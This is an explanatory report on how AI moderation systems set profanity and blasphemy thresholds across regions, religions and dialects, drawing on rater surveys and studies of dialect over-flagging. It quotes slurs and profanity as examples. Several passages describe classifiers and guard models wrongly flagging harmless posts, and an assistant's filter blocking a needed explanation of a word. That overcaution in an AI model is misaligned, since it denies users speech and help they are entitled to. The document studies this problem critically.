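# Setting profanity and blasphemy thresholds in AI moderation across regions, religions and dialects

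## Profanity, blasphemy and how moderation systems judge them

The Spanish verb *coger* is an everyday word in Spain, used for catching a bus or picking up a pen. In Mexico, Argentina, Bolivia, Venezuela and Central America, it is also a vulgar verb for having sex. Rodríguez de la Santísima Trinidad (2019), in *Acepciones con marcas de uso malsonante/despectivo y marca dialectal en el diccionario*, gathered dozens of such words from the dictionary of the Royal Spanish Academy, which marks each regional sense with a usage label and a list of countries. Another example is *concha*, which means "seashell" in Spain but is a coarse word for the vulva in Argentina.

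The Spanish verb *coger* means "to catch" or "to take" in Spain but is vulgar slang for having sex in Argentina. If a social network bans the word everywhere, it hides harmless posts from Madrid such as "voy a coger el autobús" ("I'm going to catch the bus"). If it allows the word everywhere, a crude sexual remark to a woman in Buenos Aires stays up. A separate rule for each country would fix most of this, but it would still hide harmless posts by Spaniards living in Buenos Aires.

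Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform leaves alone, limits or removes, and software now makes many of those decisions. Profanity and blasphemy are hard to moderate because the offence depends on the community as much as on the words. That community is often smaller than a country. It may be the speakers of a dialect, which is a variety of a language with its own vocabulary and grammar, spoken in a region or social group. Some states also treat blasphemy as a crime. People now talk to AI assistants often, so someone must also decide how the assistants should speak.

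### Kinds of offensive speech

Everyday talk lumps together several things that a moderation rule has to keep apart.

| Term | Meaning | Clear example | Borderline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Words that a community treats as vulgar or taboo, whether or not the speaker aims them at anyone | "The fucking train is late again" | "So where the bloody hell are you", an Australian tourism slogan |
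| Religious swearing | Everyday swearing built from sacred words, usually without any claim about religion | A Quebecer shouts "tabarnak" (from the tabernacle on a Catholic altar) at a flat tyre | "Jesus Christ!" in front of a devout aunt |
| Blasphemy | Speech that people hold to insult or show contempt for what a religion regards as sacred | An obscene joke about a prophet | "Jesus was not the son of God", which is ordinary doctrine in Islam |
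| Slur | A word that demeans people for belonging to a group | The n-word, thrown at a Black stranger | "Pájaro" ("bird"), a colloquial word for a gay man in Cuba |
| Reclaimed slur | A slur that members of the group it targets use to express solidarity, pride or affection | "We fought hard for queer rights" | A joke with "queer" in it from an account that gives no hint of who is writing |
| Insult | An attack on someone for a reason other than group membership | "You idiot" | "Cabrón", abuse in most places but also a word for a shrewd old hand in Mexico |
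| Hate speech | An attack on people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation, with or without rude words | "There is no place for homosexuals in Namibia" | "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve" |

Moderation systems and the people who write their rules disagree on borderline cases. Canada banned the "bloody hell" advert, Britain kept it off television and billboards, and Singapore censored it, according to the University of Queensland's *Global study finds Australians are third most prolific swearers* (2025).

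Profanity and hate can each occur in a sentence without the other. *Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, 2026), the source of the train, Namibia and Adam-and-Steve sentences, tested how well language models tell the two apart. Adding a stray swear word to the end of harmless sentences sharply reduced the models' accuracy. Masking the swear words in harmless profane sentences raised it, often to nearly perfect. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained for moderation, held up best. The other language models were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest current ones.

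Blasphemy and hate speech are harder to separate, because a religion is both a set of beliefs and a group of people. The Royal Spanish Academy does not try to separate them, and its label *malsonante* covers words that offend modesty, good taste or religious feeling. Some AI policies also blur the distinction. The toxicity policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026) covers content that mocks the beliefs of an identity group, so a joke about transubstantiation could count as toxic even though it doesn't attack Catholics. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications and found no shared definition of toxic content. The joke is less likely to count as hate speech under one definition they cite, which requires a direct attack on people, than under another, which includes any communication that disparages a group.

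### What gives an expression its force

Whether a word offends depends on region, religion and register. The Spanish verb *coger* means "to take" in Spain but is vulgar slang for having sex in much of Latin America. The Quebec French curse "tabarnak", from "tabernacle", gets its force from the province's Catholic past and would mean little to a Buddhist. Register, the level of formality suited to a setting, explains why a sentence that goes unnoticed between friends would be shocking in a letter from a bank.

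Even when all of those stay fixed, the speaker, the target and the audience also matter. Reclaimed slurs show that the speaker matters, but group membership alone does not settle how a slur is judged. An interviewee in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how communities regard such words, found the English f-slur more "chic" than slurs in their native language, and tied those words to class and caste. Targets vary too. Among explicitly offensive comments in software forums, *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) counted 15,692 aimed at individuals, 644 at things ("Python sucks!!!") and 263 at the writer. The Singaporean moderation project *LionGuard 2* (2025) also distinguishes between targets in its labelling rules. "Wah knn - today so hot" contains an abbreviated Hokkien obscenity, but its target is the weather, so the rules class it as socially unacceptable language,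 not as an insult or hate. The audience may be three old friends or a forum full of children. A moderation system that receives only the text of a message has little or no information about most of this.

### Systems that judge text

The oldest tool is the word list, which flags any message containing a listed term. It takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but variant spellings quickly get around it. Monash Lens' *201 ways to say ‘f\*ck’* describes a study of online English that found 597 forms of swear words, including "4rseholes". Coverage also varies by language. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested an existing lexicon built largely by translation from Italian. It flagged 53% of harmless test sentences in English and 4% in Arabic, where it also missed every hateful sentence. The test was severe because the hateful sentences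 contained no slurs or swear words and the harmless ones were designed to resemble hate. A longer version of the list that kept very common words missed fewer hateful English sentences but raised the false alarm rate to 70%.

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how abusive or offensive a text is. Developers collect thousands of examples, have people label them and train the model to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that the classifier is not given the written policy and has to infer it from the labelled examples. If the labellers treated *coger* as an obscenity, the classifier will too, and changing that means retraining it. The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free Google service that platforms now have to replace.

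A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt, reply or post breaks a safety policy. Some guard models have a fixed policy. Llama Guard 3, for example, sorts text into 14 hazard categories, including hate. Others take a policy prompt, which is a set of moderation rules in ordinary language that the model applies to each text. General-purpose models can also work from a policy prompt. Policy prompts are useful for handling regional norms because a moderator can add "in posts from Spain, treat *coger* as an ordinary verb" and see the effect within hours.

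It is less certain how closely the models follow such instructions. The policy for ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, and a reclaimed slur fits both clauses. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, audited eight language-model systems on reclaimed slurs and found that only those with a policy in the prompt could be steered. Even then, explicit definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading model, which is also slow and expensive to run on all content. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select which content the policy-reading model should assess.

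### From score to action

Most of these systems produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the system acts. ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a text violates the policy, and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes". The usual threshold is 0.5. Shieldstral, a guard model from the French company Mistral, needs several steps to apply a policy with many categories. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asked it ten separate questions about each post on the social network Bluesky, one per type of harm. A post counted as safe if every score fell below 0.5. Otherwise, it took the label with the highest score.

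Moderation systems that output labels in words also have thresholds. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, labels each text Safe, Controversial or Unsafe, and the operator decides how to treat the middle label. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) tested it with both a strict and a loose reading of that label. When Sabadin and colleagues counted only Unsafe, the smallest version flagged 40–50% of harmless test sentences in ten of eleven languages. Counting Controversial as well raised that to 78–85%.

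The system can then do nothing, or it can warn people, either by asking the author to reconsider before posting or by covering the post with a notice that readers click through. It can set an age limit, hide the post from feeds while leaving it on the site, or remove it. An assistant can also refuse a request.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes a trial on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. Perspective API scored each post in English as soon as its author created it, and Nextdoor hid posts scoring 0.70 or above from the feeds of 50,000 members. The same threshold applied in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and the researchers found no significant change in how much people visited, read or wrote. They used a lower threshold, 0.60, to count the offensive posts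 that members created, so a post scoring 0.65 counted as offensive but was not hidden. The action a platform takes matters as well as the threshold. The paper cites an earlier study on Facebook in which removing a comment and notifying its author made similar comments less likely later, while hiding it without notice had no significant effect.

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. In January 2025, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would require much higher confidence before removing posts. He called this a trade-off and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

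### Measuring the mistakes

In an invented example of the trade-off, a system scores 100 harmless and 100 harmful messages, using only five different scores for simplicity.

| Score | Harmless messages | Harmful messages | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 12 | 28 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 28 | 12 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 45 | 5 | 10% |

With the threshold at 0.6, the system acts on the top two rows. It flags 17 of the 100 harmless messages, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags, is 17%. It lets through 27 of the 100 harmful ones, so its miss rate, the share of harmful texts that it fails to flag, is 27%. At a threshold of 0.8, the false-positive rate falls to 5% and the miss rate rises to 55%.

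A moderation system is calibrated when its scores match the share of messages that are harmful. This system is calibrated, because 90% of the messages scored 0.9 are harmful, 70% of those scored 0.7, and so on. Discrimination is the ability to rank harmful messages above harmless ones. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. This system's AUC is 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

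Suppose the same system scores a second dialect as harsher than it is, so that the five scores become 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. Their order is unchanged and AUC is still 0.85, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold of 0.6 rises from 17% to 27%. This is over-flagging, a higher false-positive rate for one group's speech than for comparable speech by others. Much of the research on over-flagging concerns African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The opposite failure is under-protection, a higher miss rate for abuse in one language or dialect than in others.

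A different threshold for the second dialect would completely fix this example, but it would not help a classifier that is poor at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. Real systems can have both problems. Sabadin and colleagues, most of whom work at a moderation firm, tested an open toxicity classifier whose typical score for harmless sentences ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. Its AUC for separating these from hateful sentences did not exceed 0.64 in any language, so no threshold would have made it good at this.

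Two cautions apply to tables like the one above. First, real traffic is mostly harmless. If 100 messages in 10,000 are harmful, the first system at a threshold of 0.6 catches 73 of them but also flags 1,683 harmless ones, and its scores are no longer calibrated. Second, the two columns depend on who labelled the messages, and a labeller from Madrid and one from Mexico City would sort some of them differently.

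### Users' posts and an assistant's own words

These moderation systems are used both to judge what people post to each other and to decide what an AI assistant will say. The same software can do both. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that assesses a user's question, an assistant's answer or the pair together, under whatever policy the operator supplies.

A platform that wrongly removes a post silences its author, who may have been joking with a cousin. An assistant that wrongly declines to swear doesn't silence anyone, but it may fail at a task such as translating a film script. The assistant can also soften a word, explain it or ask what the user wants, which a platform can't do. Its developer can shape its behaviour in training and then filter its inputs and outputs, and OpenAI does both.

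Moderation tools made for one job are often used for another. The guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested were built to judge requests to a language model, which may partly explain why they did poorly on hate speech. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and apply a forum filter to an assistant's answers. For example, someone moving to Mexico City might ask an assistant why people laughed when she said she was going to *coger* a taxi. A useful answer has to explain the word's vulgar meaning, and a filter designed to keep sexual language out of a neighbourhood forum could well block that answer.

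## Finding out how offensive an expression is, and to whom

To stop a filter from blocking *coger* in Madrid, a moderator has to know how rude the word is there and in Mexico City, and how many people in each city disagree with the prevailing view. A dictionary label such as *malsonante* helps only a little, because it doesn't show whether one speaker in ten objects or nine in ten. The moderator needs something more like a table, with a row for each sense of an expression, columns for the relevant regions, settings and audiences, and cells containing local people's answers about how rude it is.

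For decades, broadcasting regulators have compiled tables of how offensive expressions are, because they have to rule on complaints about swearing on air. Their surveys are the best starting models.

### Broadcasters' surveys

New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority has tracked public opinion on offensive language since 1999, most recently in *Language that may offend in broadcasting (2025)*. The research company Verian surveyed 1,501 adults online in September 2025, with quotas for age, gender, region and ethnicity, and weighted the answers to match the census. The questions covered 31 words and 12 settings, from a breakfast radio host to a comedian performing after 8.30 pm.

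The results use two easily confused measures. The stricter one is the share of people who find a word totally unacceptable in every setting, which was 38% for "fuck". The looser one is the share who find it totally or fairly unacceptable, which was 56% for "fuck" when Verian asked about broadcasting in general. The second column of the table below gives the stricter measure, and the columns after it give the looser one for four of the settings.

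| Expression | Totally unacceptable in every setting | Stand-up comedy after 8.30 pm | TV drama or comedy, 7 to 8.30 pm | News presenter | Breakfast radio host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The n-word | 70% | 78% | 84% | 88% | 89% |
| "Cunt" | 66% | 72% | 80% | 86% | 87% |
| "Jesus Fucking Christ" | 53% | 60% | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| "Fuck" | 38% | 44% | 58% | 72% | 74% |
| "Bitch" | 32% | 38% | 48% | 65% | 67% |
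| "Arsehole" | 31% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 64% |

Disapproval of "fuck" is 30 percentage points higher for the breakfast host than for the comedian, while disapproval of the n-word is only 11 points higher. Register therefore matters a great deal for ordinary profanity and much less for the worst slurs. A single score for "fuck" would leave out most of what a moderator wants to know. However, the settings are all broadcasts by professionals to strangers. Nobody rated a message to a friend, and applying these numbers to private chats would be too strict.

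Offensiveness also depends on the audience, most clearly on their religion. "Jesus Fucking Christ" was unacceptable to 84% of Christians and 53% of people with no religion. For "fuck", the figures were 72% and 45%, while the n-word was unacceptable to 85% of both groups. Views of other words differ by ethnicity. "Coconut", which New Zealanders use as a slur for Pacific Islanders, was unacceptable to 75% of Pacific respondents and 49% of Asian ones. Some of these groups are small. Between 107 and 165 Pacific respondents rated each word, so sampling error alone could shift their percentages by eight to ten points either way.

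Opinion has moved in both directions, so changing every figure in the 2021 table by the same amount would not have brought it up to date. The share of people who found "Jesus Fucking Christ" totally unacceptable fell from 64% in 2013 to 46% in 2021, then rose to 53% in 2025. The share for "bitch" rose in every survey, from 20% in 2013 to 32%, while "mental" became more acceptable. Of the 26 words that appeared in both the 2021 and 2025 surveys, 15 had become less acceptable.

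Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has made a different trade-off between the number of words and the number of settings. *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2021, updated October 2026) describes its newest survey. The polling company Ipsos collected ratings of 183 words and phrases from 4,289 adults in March 2026. At least 1,000 people rated each expression, so each person rated roughly 43 or more on average. The survey used only two settings, before and after the 9 pm watershed, when British television may start to show adult material. Ipsos then held 24 focus groups and 10 long interviews with parents, non-parents and people from minorities, which can bring out reasons that a rating scale misses.

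For moderation, the British design suits a first pass over a long list, and the New Zealand design suits a closer look at the words that prove contentious. Both cover only the languages their organisers chose. Four of the five expressions New Zealand dropped from its list in 2025 were not English, so a platform with Māori or Samoan users would have to collect its own ratings of such expressions.

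### Asking a language model instead

Surveys cost money and take months, while a language model can rate any word for any country in seconds. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested such ratings against the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies judged 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario places one of 15 behaviours in one of 10 situations. The behaviours include "curse or swear", as well as kissing, arguing and reading the newspaper.

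The researchers had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate the average rating that people in each society would give each scenario. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers.

All four models made societies look too alike. For a typical scenario, the spread of a model's estimates across societies was 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. The correlation between estimated and surveyed ratings across societies, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, averaged .23 to .33 depending on the model, so a model might well rank two countries in the wrong order. Correcting for sampling noise raised the range only to .26 to .40.

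The models did better where vulgarity was the issue. In the study's supplement, GPT-5's correlation was .62 for kissing on the mouth, .58 for flirting and .42 for cursing or swearing, against .07 for talking. The other models ranked the behaviours in much the same order. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar conduct, so the training data would contain more about them. Swearing is therefore one of the easier cases, but a correlation of .42 still accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between societies.

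Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner test, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The survey found differences between the two countries that none of the models reproduced. A slope of 1 would mean that the models' estimated differences fully agreed with the surveyed ones, but the slopes ran from −.02 to .10 with English prompts and from −.19 to .06 with Arabic ones. A moderator who asks one of these models to separate "Arabic-speaking users" by country would get distinctions with almost no basis in what people there think. Across 16 societies, prompting in the local language raised the correlations by only .04 to .12.

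The models do much better within a single society. Their estimates correlated with the survey at .83 to .87 across the 150 scenarios, so they are good at predicting which conduct people frown on and where. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to a society's average ratings than the personal ratings of 82% of respondents from that society. For the other three models, the figure was between 46% and 58%. These comparisons also suggest that the common shortcut of asking the one colleague from a country may mislead. In some societies, though, a model did worse than nearly all respondents, with the lowest figures ranging from 2% to 17%.

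The comparison is limited because about 70% of the survey's respondents were students and the samples were not nationally representative. To check whether the large share of students explained the poor results, the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, and the correlation barely changed. Newer models may do better. "Curse or swear" is also a broad category, and a model that estimates poorly how much people mind swearing in general could still have learned the regional senses of *coger* from dictionaries.

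A language model can draft the list of expressions, explain their senses and put settings in a plausible order for one country. It should not fill in the columns that compare regions, because its errors are largest there. It also cannot keep an old table up to date. Eriksson and colleagues had models estimate how norms had changed over twenty years in scenarios from an earlier survey. Always guessing "more permissive" would have given the right direction of change for 56% of the scenarios. Only Gemini did better, with 65%.

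Leaving the region field blank is also risky, because a model may answer much as it would for one particular country. When the researchers named no society, three models gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to those it gave for Australia, with the United States second.

### Whose ratings count

A survey of the general public gives most weight to the largest groups, which are seldom the ones a slur targets. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters, using 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, LGBTQ+ people, and women. Three members of the group in question (in-group raters) and three non-members (out-group raters) scored each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the group. The researchers counted any score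 above 3 as toxic. All 828 raters lived in the United States.

In-group and out-group raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts. On the whole, out-group raters saw more toxicity, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. The reverse was true for posts about Asian people, where out-group raters more often missed harm that Asian raters recognised. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of error were roughly balanced. Because the direction of error varies by group, a fixed correction to out-group raters' scores would make the results worse for some groups.

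Some of the 27.5% must be due to chance. Agreement among the raters was modest, between 0.30 and 0.47 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so two trios drawn from the same group would also have differed on many posts. Anyone repeating the exercise should also compare two teams of in-group raters, to estimate how much disagreement arises by chance and how much remains beyond it.

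Suvarna and colleagues treat the in-group's label as correct. Existing moderation tools matched that label 63.6% of the time on average. A small Llama model that the researchers trained on in-group labels beat all of them by 5.5% on new posts from the same collection, though its training on similar material gave it an advantage.

There is a good case for the in-group standard with slurs, since members of the targeted group bear the harm and know which uses are friendly. The standard is harder to apply to profanity, which has no target group. Members of a group also disagree with each other. In New Zealand, 72% of Asian respondents found a common slur for Chinese people unacceptable, against 76% of European and 85% of Pacific respondents. The "Asian" category includes people of Indian and Filipino descent as well as Chinese, so it may be too broad to identify the people the slur targets. A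 platform that wants the views of Chinese New Zealanders has to recruit them specifically.

The wording of the question also affects whose view the numbers represent. A tolerant Muslim could reasonably answer no to "Does this offend you?" but yes to both "Would this offend Muslims?" and "Should a broadcaster be allowed to say this?" Suvarna and colleagues asked raters to judge the effect on the group, so a score from a rater outside the group is a guess about other people's feelings. Verian asked about acceptability in broadcasting. Neither set of numbers directly measures how many of a platform's own users a post would upset.

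The surrounding conversation also changes the ratings. Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-4o write a preceding comment and a reply for the posts, in friendly and hostile versions, and collected new ratings for 4,302 of these exchanges. The added context reduced disagreement between insiders and outsiders on posts about Black and Asian people but increased it on posts about the other groups.

### Why region is a poor guide to a person and a useful guide to a population

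Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, divide each person's judgement of a text into three parts:

*judgement = baseline + group shift + individual residue*

The baseline is how a broad mix of people would see the text. The group shift is how far people with a given background tend to differ from that baseline on the text. The residue is everything else about the person, and it averages to zero within the group.

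In an invented example, 60% of people in one region and 40% in another find an expression offensive, and the two regions have equal populations. The baseline is 50%, and the regional shifts are plus and minus 10 points. Someone guessing whether a particular person finds the expression offensive would be right half the time without knowing the region and 60% of the time knowing it. Region accounts for only 4% of the variation between individuals. If we pick one person at random from each region, there is a 16% chance that the person from the region with the lower rate is offended and the other is not.

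If we ask 200 people in each region, however, the individual differences largely cancel out. If one person's residue has variance σ², the average residue of *n* people has variance σ²/*n*. Its typical size therefore shrinks with the square root of *n*, so asking four times as many people halves it, while the group shift stays the same size. With 200 people in each region, the 20-point gap is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a country with 100,000 users in each region, the same expression would offend 20,000 more people in the first than in the second. That is a good reason for a moderator to consider the gap when setting a rule for a whole region, though it is not much help in judging what one user feels.

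Real data look much like the example. Wang and colleagues analysed three collections in which many people had rated the same English texts. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged a given text, and in two of the collections none explained as much as 3%. Two raters from the same group agreed only slightly more often than two from different groups, and the largest gap was 3.1 percentage points.

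The researchers then tested whether language models predict offence better when given information about the rater. They prompted nine models, without further training, either with no information about the rater or with the rater's profile and an instruction to reason about it. Accuracy on individual raters was about 59% both ways, but the profile and instruction improved predictions of the share of all raters who would take offence. The correlation between predicted and real shares rose from .43 to .54, and the average squared error fell by a third. In separate models that the researchers trained for the task, profiles made individual predictions slightly worse but still cut the error for the population by more than a third.

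Most of the improvement seems to come from correcting the models' tendency to overestimate agreement. Without profiles, they predicted that 37% of the texts would each draw objections from fewer than 10% of people, when the true figure was 17%. Profiles and reasoning lowered the prediction to 26%, apparently by making the models allow for differences between people. The best version beat chance by less than four percentage points at predicting which group would react unusually to which text, so adding "the user is from Japan" to a prompt is no replacement for ratings by Japanese people.

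Studies that compare countries directly also find real regional differences and much larger personal ones. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate English social media comments on a five-point scale from not offensive at all to extremely offensive. The study grouped the countries into eight regions, and ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 possible pairs of regions. Raters from the Arab region gave the highest average score, 1.19, and those from East Asia and from Oceania the lowest, 0.80. But differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in scores, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region.

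Half of the raters had received a definition of extremely offensive language, which covered profanity and vulgar words meant to insult someone. Regional differences were smaller among these raters but did not disappear. Moral outlook explained part of the regional pattern. People who cared more about protecting others from harm, or about bodily and spiritual purity, gave higher scores, and how far their moral concerns were from their own country's average mattered most. Every comment was in English and every rater was fluent in it, so the study cannot show how people in Egypt or Brazil respond to insults in Arabic or Portuguese.

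The small percentages in both studies are averages over many texts, and a person's group can matter much more for particular expressions. By a rough calculation from the New Zealand figures, religion accounts for about 10% of the variation in whether Christians and people without a religion found "Jesus Fucking Christ" unacceptable, but none of the variation for the n-word. A table of ratings should therefore show believers' and non-believers' ratings separately for some expressions and combine them for others.

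Deciding which rows need them is difficult, according to *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026). The paper analysed four collections of ratings with a method that accounts for some raters being strict in general and some texts being offensive to nearly everyone. In two of the collections, no trait of the raters had a clear effect by itself. Traits mattered in combination with the text. For example, the more hateful words a comment contained, the more the ratings of older and younger people differed.

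Maurer and colleagues also split the raters of D3CODE into two random groups and analysed each separately. D3CODE is a later dataset from Davani and colleagues, again with 4,309 raters. The groups had rated the same texts and had nearly the same make-up, but only about half of the effects appeared in both. A link between living in Egypt and reacting to abusive words appeared in only one group. The smaller samples may explain some of the failures to replicate, but a moderator who had seen only the group with the Egypt link would have based a rule on it.

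### Building a table of local ratings

The first step is to list expressions. Complaints and appeals are the best source because they show where the current rules go wrong. Regional dictionaries, local staff, a language model and the raters themselves can add more. When Verian asked people at the end of the New Zealand survey whether any other words would be unacceptable in a broadcast, 28% suggested some. Each sense of an expression needs its own row, with an example sentence that a real user might write, because nobody can sensibly rate *coger* on its own. Where an expression depends on the preceding message, raters should see that message too.

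Regions should match speech communities more closely than national borders. It helps to record where raters grew up, where they live now and which variety of the language they use at home, so that a Spaniard living in Buenos Aires isn't counted as an Argentine. Asking raters about two or three settings is enough to begin with, such as a private chat, a public forum and a business's customer service. For each setting, raters should be told who would see the message.

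The number of raters needed depends on how small a difference the survey has to detect. When opinion is evenly split, 100 raters give a percentage accurate to within about 10 points, 400 to within 5 and 1,500 to within 2.5. Rating fifty expressions with 100 raters each in four regions takes 20,000 ratings, or 40 from each of 500 people, the per-person workload that Davani and colleagues used. Each additional setting that needs its own ratings adds the same number again.

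Quotas stop the sample from filling up with whoever is easiest to recruit. Davani and colleagues allowed no more than 60% of either gender in a region and no more than 60% aged 18 to 30, and required at least 15% aged 50 or over. For a slur, the sample also needs many more members of the targeted group than a proportional sample would include, and weighting can correct for this in the overall average. Maurer and colleagues similarly recommend having many women of different backgrounds judge slurs against women.

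Texts should be assigned to raters at random. In one of the datasets that Maurer and colleagues studied, texts full of slang and misspellings happened to go to more Hindu raters, who tended to find them harmless. A model trained on those ratings could learn a connection between religion and slang that doesn't exist. A few control items also help exclude raters who click at random. Davani and colleagues included five among each person's 40 items.

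Before rating an expression, people should say whether they know it. In New Zealand, 42% of people surveyed did not know what "gypped" meant, and the published percentages for each word leave out those who had never come across it. The share who don't know a word is also useful, because a slur that few people recognise can stay up unreported for a long time. Raters also need to know what "offensive" means in the question. Organisers should decide in advance whether to tell raters anything about the writer, since a writer's dialect can alter the ratings.

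The finished table should keep the whole spread of answers. Two expressions can both average 3 on a five-point scale, one because everybody finds it slightly rude and the other because half the raters find it harmless and half find it outrageous. They call for different treatment, but an average or a majority vote hides the difference. The invented rows below show one way to set out the results for a public forum.

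| Sentence | Raters | Number | Harmless | Slightly rude | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Voy a coger el autobús" | Madrid | 120 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| "Voy a coger el autobús" | Buenos Aires, raised in Argentina | 120 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| "Voy a coger el autobús" | Buenos Aires, raised in Spain | 40 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| A sexual remark with *coger* | Buenos Aires, raised in Argentina | 120 | 9% | 26% | 65% |

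The file behind the table should record every individual answer, along with an anonymous code for the rater, the rater's background and the date. Someone can later use it to regroup the raters, train a classifier or work out where to set a cut-off without running the survey again.

Results from small groups of raters can be misleading. A standard remedy is to move each group's result towards the overall figure, with a larger adjustment for groups with fewer raters. Suppose that 80% of 20 raters in a small region object to an expression, against 50% overall. If the overall figure counts as much as 40 additional raters, the estimate for the region becomes 60%. As more people in the region answer, their responses count for more in the estimate. The number 40 is a judgement call, and a statistician can estimate a better one from how much regions differ on other expressions. Before a separate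 rule for a region goes live, the difference that justifies it should also appear in a second sample.

Every row needs a renewal date. The New Zealand surveys of 2013, 2018, 2021 and 2025 were three to five years apart, and Ofcom's British studies of 2005, 2010, 2016, 2021 and 2026 were five or six years apart. Those gaps are probably too long for online slang, which would benefit from a yearly check. News can also make a rating out of date between surveys. The share of New Zealanders who found "cunt" totally unacceptable rose by nine percentage points in four years, and the Broadcasting Standards Authority thinks that heated public arguments about the word, some of them in parliament, may be the reason. A surge in complaints about an expression is a good reason to rate it again early.

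The questions should stay the same from one round to the next, or at least overlap. In the New Zealand results for news presenters, disapproval of "bitch" rose from 25% in 2018 to 64% in 2021, and disapproval of nearly every other word rose similarly. For interviewees on the same programmes, disapproval of "bitch" rose only from 50% to 54%. A change in the questionnaire is a more likely explanation than such a large shift in opinion about presenters alone. If a question has to change, asking half the raters the old version and half the new one shows how much of the difference comes from the wording.

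## What studies show about the flagging of dialects and in-group speech

In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective API once gave the AAE sentence a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for the standard English version. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) uses the pair to illustrate over-flagging. The people who labelled Perspective's training data saw only the text of each comment, with no information about who wrote it.

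### How a harmless post ends up hidden

The error can begin with the raters. Someone who doesn't speak AAE may read hostility into "his ass" and mark the sentence as offensive. To test how much a rater's knowledge matters, Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of online workers rate the same 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its likely dialect as estimated by software, and the third received instructions that encouraged them to think about the writer's likely race.

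Workers with no extra information said that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. That share fell to 33.1% when workers saw the dialect and 30.1% when they considered race. Considering race also reduced how often workers were offended themselves, from 26.9% to 18% of ratings.

Labels therefore depend partly on what raters know about the writer. The experiment could not show whether the lower ratings were more accurate, because nobody had established which tweets were actually abusive. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, Suvarna and colleagues' comparison of in-group and out-group raters suggests that out-group raters tend to overestimate toxicity in posts about Black people.

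Developers train classifiers on labels such as "offensive" and "abusive." Sap and colleagues estimated how closely each tweet in two widely used collections resembled African American English (AAE). In a collection of about 25,000 tweets from 2017, the correlation between resemblance to AAE and the label "offensive" was 0.42. In a collection of about 100,000 from 2018, the correlation with the label "abusive" was 0.35.

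The way researchers gathered the tweets may have added to the problem. For the 2017 collection, they searched for terms from an online database of hate speech, and raters labelled 77% of the resulting tweets offensive. Some such terms are far more common in AAE than in other English, so the collection would contain few examples of harmless AAE for training a model.

A classifier learns which words and phrases go with a label, even when the label is wrong. Suppose raters mark 30 of 100 harmless posts in African American English as abusive, but only 5 of 100 harmless posts in standard English. A model that reproduces their labels perfectly will flag the same posts, and testing it against those labels will show no errors.

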